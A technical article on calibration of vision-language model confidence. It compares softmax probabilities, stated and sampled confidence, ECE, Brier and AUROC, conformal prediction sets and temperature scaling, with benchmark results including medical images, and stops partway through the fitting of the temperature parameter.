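# Calibration of vision-language model confidence: softmax probabilities compared with conformal prediction sets

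## Confidence, calibration and prediction sets: the basic ideas

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read diagrams, answer questions about photographs and, more riskily, interpret medical images. The models make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Benchmark accuracy gives the overall error rate but does not identify which answers a user should distrust, so each answer needs its own measure of uncertainty. The most common measure is a probability, the model's confidence in the answer. The main alternative is a prediction set, which lists all the answers that remain plausible instead of giving only one.

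### From an image to a probability

A vision-language model might receive a chest X-ray, a question about what it shows, and four options: A (pneumonia), B (pleural effusion), C (pneumothorax) and D (no abnormality). *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a model usually produces an answer. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the image vectors and the question text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

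Predicting the next token means computing a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers word the prompt so that the next token is the answer itself: Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, ended every prompt with "Only respond with the option letter". The logits of interest are then the ones for the letters A to D at the last position of the prompt. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, spell out this recipe for text-only models, and it carries over to images unchanged. They discard all the other logits and pass the option letters' logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ through the softmax function:

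$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the four logits are 3.2, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 24.5, 6.7, 1.5 and 0.6, which sum to 33.3, so the softmax probabilities are 0.74, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02. The model's answer is A, and its confidence is the top probability, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k = 0.74$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a study of image and document classifiers, uses this convention, and most later work takes its definitions from that paper.

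Because of the division by the sum, only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four leaves every probability unchanged. For the same reason, log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return instead of logits, work equally well, since a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use log-probabilities to compute the same quantity for GPT-4o as for open models.

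A drawback is that the shares always add up to 1, even when most of the model's next-token probability lay on a word that is not an option letter, or when every option is wrong. Ye and colleagues, and later Kostumov and colleagues, added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to each question. These options can take some of the probability, but adding them also changes the shares of the original options. If each had a logit of 0.4 in the X-ray example, the share of A would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, although the logit for A had not changed. The softmax probability of A therefore depends on which other options are listed, and can't be read on its own as an estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

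The softmax probability of a model's answer carries information that accuracy does not. One model may choose A with a probability of 0.74 and another with 0.30, barely above the other options, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores both the same.

### Stated and sampled confidence

Softmax confidence requires access to logits or log-probabilities, which some providers do not offer. When Azad and colleagues ran their study, the interfaces for Gemini and Claude returned no token probabilities. Without them, researchers can still ask the model to state its confidence as a probability, in words or digits. Papers call this verbalized confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, note that it works with models that return only text, needs no repeated sampling, and can be read by ordinary users.

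A model's stated confidence is also a different quantity from its softmax probability. Dang and colleagues asked models to write a probability for each option and noted that these numbers need not sum to 1. For the X-ray, a model might write 90% for A and 60% for B, which could mean that both are plausible, or it might give every option a low number. Dang and colleagues also found that the stated number and the softmax probability often differed on the same questions. A model can write a high number for an option whose letter had a modest softmax probability.

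A model's stated confidence may depend little on the reasoning that led to its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this by replacing parts of the model's reasoning, deleting them, or leaving in passages that expressed doubt about the reasoning. The stated confidence changed little. The paper attributes this to models drawing on learned base rates, roughly how often answers of this sort turn out to be right. If that is correct, a written "90%" gives the user less information about this particular X-ray than it seems to.

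In a hybrid method known as P(true), one shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads off the softmax probability of "true". *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) groups P(true) with the stated-confidence methods because the model is judging itself, though P(true) needs logits, as the softmax method does.

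Sampled confidence takes a third approach: put the same question several times, let the model choose its tokens partly at random, and see how far the answers agree. If seven of ten runs give A, two give B and one gives C, the agreement is 0.7. With free-form answers two replies can mean the same in different words, so the usual measure, semantic entropy, first groups replies by meaning and then computes

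$$-\sum_{c} q_c \log q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the weight of group $c$, in the simplest version its share of the replies. Ten identical answers give 0; the 7–2–1 split gives 0.80.

On multiple-choice questions, this method often can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Seifi and colleagues drew ten samples per question from twelve models and found that the answers fell into an average of 1.4 groups on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 2.3 on MMMU, a set of college-level ones. On most ScienceQA questions, therefore, all ten samples agreed, whether the answer was right or wrong. The method also needs about eleven passes through the model, while the softmax probability of the chosen letter needs no extra passes beyond the one that produces the answer. Since most of the evidence on vision-language models comes from multiple-choice questions, the softmax probability is the natural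 starting point.

### Calibration

Whichever way one obtains a confidence, the first thing to ask of it is whether it matches how often the model is right. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

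Calibration is defined over a population of questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. The same model may be calibrated on school science diagrams and poorly calibrated on X-rays.

Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A plot of each bin's accuracy against its confidence is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. With $n$ answers and bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

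$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. It gets three wrong, at confidences 0.45, 0.85 and 0.95. With bins of width 0.2, the answers fall into three bins.

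| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5 | 0.92 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The ECE is 0.25. The middle bin is underconfident and the top bin is overconfident, and the two errors add because the formula takes absolute values. Without the bins they would nearly cancel, because average confidence over all ten answers is 0.77 and accuracy is 0.70.

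That near-cancellation points to a weakness of ECE. Merging the upper two bins lowers it from 0.25 to 0.07, although the answers and confidences are unchanged. Small bins tend to overstate the error instead, since three right answers out of three is weak evidence of 100% accuracy. ECE figures are comparable only when the bins and the number of questions are similar; Xuan and colleagues and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, both use ten bins. Kostumov and colleagues also object that ECE, though popular, gives no formal guarantee about calibration errors. ECE is also an average, which can hide a large gap in a single bin. Where reliable confidence is necessary, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.32 here.

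The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, avoids bins. Write $o_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. (Brier's own version sums the squared errors over all the options; this one scores only the answer the model chose.) For the ten answers above it is 0.232, and some 70% of that comes from just two of them, the wrong answers at 0.85 and 0.95. The square makes confident mistakes expensive.

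### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A hospital that used it to decide which cases to send to a radiologist would have to send every case or none.

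This model's confidence does not rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. The constant model scores 0.5, no better than chance. In the ten-answer example there are 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them, counting each tie as half, for an AUROC of 0.52.

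Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the answers it gives a 98% probability of being right are always wrong. Each of the three cases below has ten answers, seven of which are right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
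| The ten values in the example | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is by far the easiest to repair. Remapping its confidences without changing their order leaves AUROC the same, so a remapping could move 0.99 close to 1 and 0.98 close to 0. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, is the best-known repair, though it makes a gentler change. No remapping can fix the constant model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score is worth reporting because it responds to both properties, but it combines them in one number, which is how the constant model gets the best score in the table even though it can't rank its answers.

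Uncertainty estimates for vision-language models can have similar calibration error but differ in how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Seifi and colleagues compared a dozen or so estimation methods on five benchmarks, some multiple-choice and some free-form. They used a small labelled sample to map each method's scores to error probabilities, then measured ECE. Every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, as did predicting the same error rate every time. But the methods' average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74, and the Brier score ranked them in much the same order as AUROC did. ECE measured after this recalibration therefore didn't distinguish useful estimators from a constant prediction.

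Stated confidence did badly in the same comparison, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.71 for P(true). Of the stated figures that the researchers could parse, 80.7% were the maximum value, whether the answer was right or wrong. Most of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares were therefore tied, which kept the score low.

Someone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept needs both properties. Ranking determines which answers pass, but a user who accepts answers at 0.9 or above can expect at least 90% of them to be right only if the confidences are calibrated.

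### Prediction sets

A prediction set expresses doubt by its length. For a clear X-ray the set might be {A}; for a murkier one, {A, B}; for a hopeless one, all four options. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with three photographs of a fox squirrel, each harder to recognise than the last. Conformal prediction, a procedure that uses labelled examples to decide how long the lists must be, attaches a promise to such sets. If $C(X)$ is the set for question $X$ and $\alpha$ is an error rate that the user picks, say 0.1, then

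$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, provided that the labelled examples and the new questions come from the same source, but it applies to the average over questions, not to any one X-ray. A softmax probability has no such guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates call it a heuristic notion of uncertainty, one that may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy". A set that lists all four options always contains the right answer but doesn't narrow the choice, so a hit rate means little without the average set size.

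That hit rate is called coverage, but the word has two meanings in the literature. In work on conformal prediction, such as that of Azad and colleagues, coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. In work on selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer, it is the share of questions the system does answer. Seifi and colleagues use this second meaning when they report the largest coverage a system can reach while keeping its error rate under 20%. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right has 60% coverage in this second sense, but its conformal coverage can't be calculated without its prediction sets. Here, coverage always has the conformal meaning, and the share of questions a system answers is called its answer rate.

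Softmax confidence scores and conformal prediction sets usually start from the same softmax probabilities, but they give the user different outputs. A confidence score is one number per answer, and its usefulness depends on how well it is calibrated and how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A prediction set is a list of answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate, but it may be too long to act on. The question is which is more useful when a model is interpreting an image and mistakes have consequences.

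## How well calibrated the raw confidence of vision-language models is

On easy multiple-choice questions, the calibration error of a vision-language model's raw softmax probabilities is often only a few percentage points. On hard ones it is commonly 15 to 50 points, mostly because confidence is too high. The confidence a model writes in its answer is less well calibrated than its softmax probabilities on most image benchmarks, and on medical images it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

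### Before and after visual fine-tuning

In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured how confidence changes as developers turn a language model into a vision-language model. The developers of LLaVA, an open model, first trained only the projector. In the second stage, visual fine-tuning, they trained the projector and the language model together on instructions about images. Chen and colleagues took softmax confidences from two sizes of LLaVA after each stage, and from Qwen-VL and its fine-tuned version, Qwen-VL-Chat. Their results on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, were as follows.

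| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, before | 0.542 | 0.448 | −0.094 | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-7B, after | 0.741 | 0.757 | +0.016 | 0.075 |
| LLaVA-13B, before | 0.636 | 0.423 | −0.213 | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-13B, after | 0.741 | 0.836 | +0.095 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL, before | 0.742 | 0.604 | −0.138 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, after | 0.762 | 0.755 | −0.007 | 0.079 |

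All three models were underconfident before fine-tuning, and in every pair fine-tuning raised confidence more than accuracy. ECE still fell, because much of the added confidence corrected the earlier underconfidence. LLaVA-13B became overconfident, with a gap of 0.387 between confidence and accuracy in its worst bin. Qwen-VL-Chat's average confidence is within 0.01 of its accuracy, yet its ECE is 0.079, because overconfidence in some bins nearly cancels underconfidence in others when averaged.

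On their other image benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that ECE sometimes rose after fine-tuning but more often fell. They concluded that fine-tuning has no consistent effect on calibration. These models are now old, and the figures are mainly useful for showing how confidence changes during training.

### Harder questions, larger errors

The same fine-tuned models did much worse on MMLU, a set of text-only exam questions from many subjects. LLaVA-13B had an average confidence of 0.739 there and an accuracy of 0.431. Compared with MMBench, its accuracy was 31 points lower but its confidence only 10 points lower. For LLaVA-7B the drops were 32 and 12 points, and for Qwen-VL-Chat 26 and 16. (MMLU has no images, so difficulty is not the only thing that changed.)

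People tend to become more overconfident as questions get harder and can be underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in eleven large language models, using questions without images and a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on school science questions, which were easy for them.

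Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probability from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability averaged 9.6%. Models marketed as reasoning models did better than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

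Michael and colleagues' simplest explanation for why overconfidence grows with difficulty is that difficulty directly lowers accuracy, while confidence, which is only a noisy signal of accuracy, falls by less. If accuracy drops by 30 points and confidence by 10, overconfidence grows by 20. LLaVA's results fit this explanation well.

Dang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of easy and hard benchmarks for image questions, measuring both softmax and stated confidence for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table averages their results for four open models: MiniCPM-V-2.6, InternVL2.5-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It lists the benchmarks from highest average accuracy (91%) to lowest (43%).

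| Benchmark | Softmax ECE | Softmax AUROC | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| MMBench (general) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| ConBench (consistency) | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level, many subjects) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

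Softmax ECE rises and AUROC falls at every step down the table. The hard-easy effect accounts for the rise in ECE, but the fall in AUROC is a separate and worse problem, because a remapping that keeps the order of the confidences can't fix it. On MMMU-Pro, where a user would most want a warning, the softmax probability of these four models ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than chance.

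GPT-4o is a partial exception. Its softmax ECE was 0.08 on both ScienceQA and MMBench and 0.28 on MMStar, but only 0.15 on MMMU-Pro, where its AUROC was 0.71. GPT-4o-mini had similar results except on MMStar, where its ECE was very high at 0.44.

### Softmax and stated confidence on the same questions

For all four models in the table, softmax probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did on five of the six benchmarks, while stated confidence ranked them better on MMMU-Pro. InternVL2.5-4B's softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.32 on MMMU-Pro, which means that when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher probability about two-thirds of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78. Which measure is closer to accuracy also varies. On MMStar, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.19, less than half that of its softmax probability.

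A model's softmax probability and its stated confidence can also disagree sharply on a single question. Dang and colleagues show right answers with a softmax probability of about 90% and a stated confidence below 60%, in one case 25%. In other examples, the model gave a wrong answer and stated 100% confidence, although its softmax probabilities were spread over several options. A user who saw only the text would have had no warning. Because of this disagreement, Dang and colleagues combined the two numbers into one.

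The calibration of stated confidence varies widely between models. On MMBench, Dang and colleagues report an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.05 for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which often stated its highest confidence for wrong answers. The commercial models also had a low ECE on ScienceQA, at 0.06 to 0.07. But on MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o was wrong in about 67% of its answers overall and about 81% of those in which it stated the most confidence, so keeping only its most confident answers would have raised the error rate.

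Part of the variation comes from the procedure. When a model left out its confidence or ignored the required format, Dang and colleagues entered 50%. This keeps every question in the sample, but a model that often breaks the format gets many identical values, which distort its ECE and pull its AUROC towards 0.5. The wording of the request also matters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B's stated confidence on MMBench from 0.168 to 0.070 but made MiniCPM-V-2.6 worse. None of the six wordings Dang and colleagues tried was best throughout.

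Xuan and colleagues also found that stated confidence was systematically miscalibrated across types of vision-language model, according to the summary in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026). Erol cites earlier work in which models stated nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the picture.

### An implausible figure for GPT-4o

The highest softmax ECE that Dang and colleagues report is 0.55, for GPT-4o on the diagram benchmark AI2D. GPT-4o-mini has an ECE of 0.49, while the five open models range from 0.04 to 0.12 on the same diagrams. Dang and colleagues attribute the high figure to the complexity of the task, but their own results suggest a fault in the scoring.

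The evidence is in two other measures they report. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, rewards a ranking that puts right answers first, and a random ranking scores about the model's accuracy, $a$. The normalised version, AUPRC-N, removes that baseline. Dang and colleagues describe it only in words; if they used the usual formula, then

$$\text{AUPRC-N} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - a}{1 - a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{AUPRC-N}}{1 - \text{AUPRC-N}}$$

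GPT-4o's AUPRC of 0.237 and AUPRC-N of 0.037 on AI2D imply an accuracy of about 21%. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-4o-mini and between 76% and 82% for the five open models. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

The paper's accuracy table, however, lists 68% for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's AUROC on AI2D is 0.53, so its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If its accuracy were 68%, each confidence bin should therefore have an accuracy near 68%. Confidence is the largest of four shares and can't be below 0.25, so the gap between confidence and accuracy should not exceed about 0.43 in any bin. An average gap of 0.55 would then require a very unusual arrangement of answers. An accuracy of 21% and an average confidence of about 0.76 would easily produce that gap.

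Matching a competent model's answers against the wrong option labels would be expected to produce chance accuracy, an AUROC near 0.5 and high confidence. This explanation is inferred from published figures, and the paper reports no such error. Still, the figure of 0.55 is poor evidence that GPT-4o is badly calibrated on diagrams.

The accuracy table isn't a reliable check either. It lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 59% on MMBench, where the AUPRC figures imply 88%. On MMMU-Pro, the AUPRC figures imply accuracies of 54% for InternVL2.5-4B and 37% for GPT-4o. A model with only four billion parameters is unlikely to outperform GPT-4o, which casts some doubt on the reversal found on that benchmark. The rise in ECE from easy to hard benchmarks is more trustworthy than any single value because it recurs across models.

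### Short answers and long ones

Softmax confidence takes a different form when the model writes its own answer instead of choosing a letter. There are no options to normalise over, so Erol used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

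Confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.74. Erol applied this measure to two models small enough to run on phones and other local devices: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, and captioned 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection.

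On VQAv2, all 2,000 of Qwen's answers fell in the top confidence bin, with an average confidence of 0.999. Only 55.6% were correct, which gives an ECE of 0.443. A threshold below that confidence level accepts every answer, including the 44% that are wrong, while a threshold above it accepts almost none. SmolVLM2 was less accurate, at 47.8%, but its confidences were spread over several bins and its ECE was lower, at 0.228.

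Erol cautions that the 0.999 may come partly from the method. Answers to VQAv2 questions are very short, and an instruction-tuned model can put nearly all its next-token probability on one short reply, which pushes the measure towards 1 regardless of how good the model's judgement is. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because Erol counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. "Sofa" would be marked wrong if the reference was "couch". Neither point makes the 0.999 more useful for deciding which answers to accept.

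Both models were less overconfident on captions. Qwen's confidence stayed in the top bin, but 91% of its captions counted as correct, so its ECE was only 0.087. SmolVLM2's captions were correct 92% of the time, but most had confidences between 0.37 and 0.63, giving an ECE of 0.431. A caption can be worded well in many ways, and the token probability is split among them, so low confidence can reflect uncertainty about phrasing and none about the picture. Erol's test for captions was also lenient, requiring only one content word in common with the reference. Between the two tasks, Qwen went from badly overconfident to nearly calibrated and SmolVLM2 from moderately overconfident to badly underconfident, so a threshold chosen on one task would fail on the other.

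The comparison doesn't reveal whether compression harms calibration, because the two models differ in size, precision and design all at once.

### Medical questions

Medical images are the main high-stakes case, and calibration on them is poor. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models of modest size on 1,179 closed-ended questions from three medical datasets. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo are general models. The other two are medical models. LLaVA-Med was fine-tuned on biomedical data, and MedVLM-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to reason about medical questions. Du and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a stated confidence, then repeated the test with their own method for improving calibration.

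| Model | ECE | AUROC | ECE after repair | AUROC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The unrepaired AUROC values are more worrying, because a radiology department that used LLaVA-Med's stated confidence to choose which answers to double-check would do no better than by choosing at random.

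One method for correcting a vision-language model's confidence starts with a prompt warning the model that it will be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence. A second prompt challenges its answer. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, then uses the question, the answer, the original confidence and the model's reply to the challenge to produce a new confidence. The warning alone barely changed expected calibration error (ECE), and slightly raised it for three of the four models. The full procedure cut ECE by 40% on average.

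That is a large improvement in ECE, but even a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have a low ECE. After the repair, AUROC was still between 0.55 and 0.59. For MedVLM-R1, a much simpler prompt that asked for several guesses with a probability for each gave a better AUROC (0.61) but a higher ECE (0.20). So the interrogation mostly lowered confidences that were generally too high.

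Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration, because LLaVA-Med had the largest calibration error. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the smallest. Two medical models trained in different ways aren't enough to tell whether medical training is the cause.

These results cover only stated confidence. The same models' softmax probabilities might rank answers to these questions better, as they did on most of Dang and colleagues' general benchmarks.

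### Newer models

The stated confidence of the best recent language models is much better calibrated than these figures suggest, at least on text. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions were divided equally among spatial reasoning, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and details no one could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

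The models were compared by Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning effort mostly helped, with scores of 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

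The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so some of Opus's advantage over weaker models comes from answering more questions correctly. But its confidences were also informative, because they spanned the whole range and its answers were right more often at higher values. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give 25% confidence and were right more often than that, but underconfidence is a safer mistake than overconfidence.

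For current frontier models, ConfidenceBench is indirect evidence about confidence on image questions, because none of its 200 questions has an image and good judgement about text may not carry over to pictures. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on photographs, but it measured whether uncertainty scores pick out poor photographs and unclear questions, not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

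### Where the overconfidence comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes of miscalibration, including instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Earlier work on text-only models found good calibration after pre-training and overconfidence after instruction tuning. The MMBench results of Chen and colleagues fit this pattern better than their own conclusion suggests, since confidence rose more than accuracy in all three pairs. The effect on calibration depends on how confident the model was relative to its accuracy beforehand. All three models started out underconfident on MMBench, and two ended with confidence close to their accuracy.

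Some overconfidence is already present in the language model before it is connected to an image encoder. On MMLU, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, the language models underlying LLaVA, had average confidences 0.21 and 0.25 above their accuracy. The corresponding LLaVA models had gaps of 0.22 and 0.31. Chen and colleagues found similarly small changes, in both directions, for the other pairs they compared.

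The language model's priors, its expectations about what usually appears in a scene, can also lead to confident errors. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model may answer "yellow" with high confidence for a green one, because the text alone makes that word likely. Erol had GPT-4o classify 100 wrong VQAv2 answers each from Qwen and SmolVLM2. It attributed 11 of Qwen's errors and 3 of SmolVLM2's to such priors. In 43 of Qwen's errors, the model missed an object or got its properties wrong, and another 24 concerned position or number. These counts are rough because GPT-4o saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture. They suggest that misperception is a more common source of error than priors, but they don't show which kind of error comes with the most confidence.

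Models' confidence falls to some extent when an image is hard to read, which makes misperception less harmful. Chen and colleagues found that models were more confident when an accurate written description replaced the image, although the difference was small after visual fine-tuning. Adding noise to the image lowered confidence, and adding sentences of description raised it again.

A drop in confidence on bad images is useful only if it is largest where the model goes wrong, and the evidence for that is weaker. Wang and colleagues degraded images and questions step by step and found that the rise in uncertainty correlated only weakly with right answers turning wrong. They also found that some scores that seemed good at detecting unclear inputs may have been responding to the length of the answer. Confidence can therefore fall on blurred photographs in general but stay high on the one the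 model misreads.

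## The case for repairing softmax probabilities

A model that is overconfident in a consistent way is easy to correct. If its answers with a softmax probability of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, a user with enough labelled examples can learn this and read 0.95 as 0.80. Supporters of this approach, called recalibration, can therefore accept that raw confidence is often wrong. They want the corrected number because it is a single probability for each answer, it takes almost no compute, and a user can put it directly into a decision.

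### Deciding by expected cost

Suppose a radiology department can either accept the model's answer or refer the image to a radiologist. Referral costs $c_r$ whatever the image shows, a wrong answer costs $c_e$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

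With a referral cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the threshold for accepting an answer is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. An answer with a probability of 0.97 has an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of referral, so the department should accept it. The X-ray answer with a probability of 0.74 has an expected cost of 5.2, so the image should go to the radiologist. If the error cost later falls to 5, the threshold becomes 0.80 without any refitting.

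The probabilities of the other options are useful too, because some mistakes are worse than others. In the X-ray example, the model gave pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) a probability of 0.04. If missing one counts as a loss of 100, that risk alone has an expected loss of 4, which is enough to justify referral even if every other mistake counted as zero. The usual definition of calibration covers only the answer the model chose, but this use also requires the 0.04 to be right.

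All of this depends on $p$ being close to the actual probability that the answer is correct. If a model gives 0.97 to answers that are right 80% of the time, the department expects each accepted answer to cost 0.6 on average, but the actual average is 4, four times the cost of referral.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

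$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one above 1 moves them closer together and one below 1 moves them further apart. The X-ray logits were 3.2, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.5. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 1.6, 0.95, 0.2 and −0.25, which changes the probabilities from 0.74, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02 to 0.52, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.08. With $T = 0.5$, the top probability would rise to 0.93.

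The model's answer is A in all three cases. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the largest logit still gets the largest probability. The repair therefore can't reduce accuracy, which makes it safe to add to a model that already works.

Fitting $T$ requires labelled questions, preferably ones the model did not see in training. For each candidate value of $T$, one looks up the probability that the rescaled softmax gives to the right option $y_i$ of each question and computes the average negative log-likelihood:

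$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

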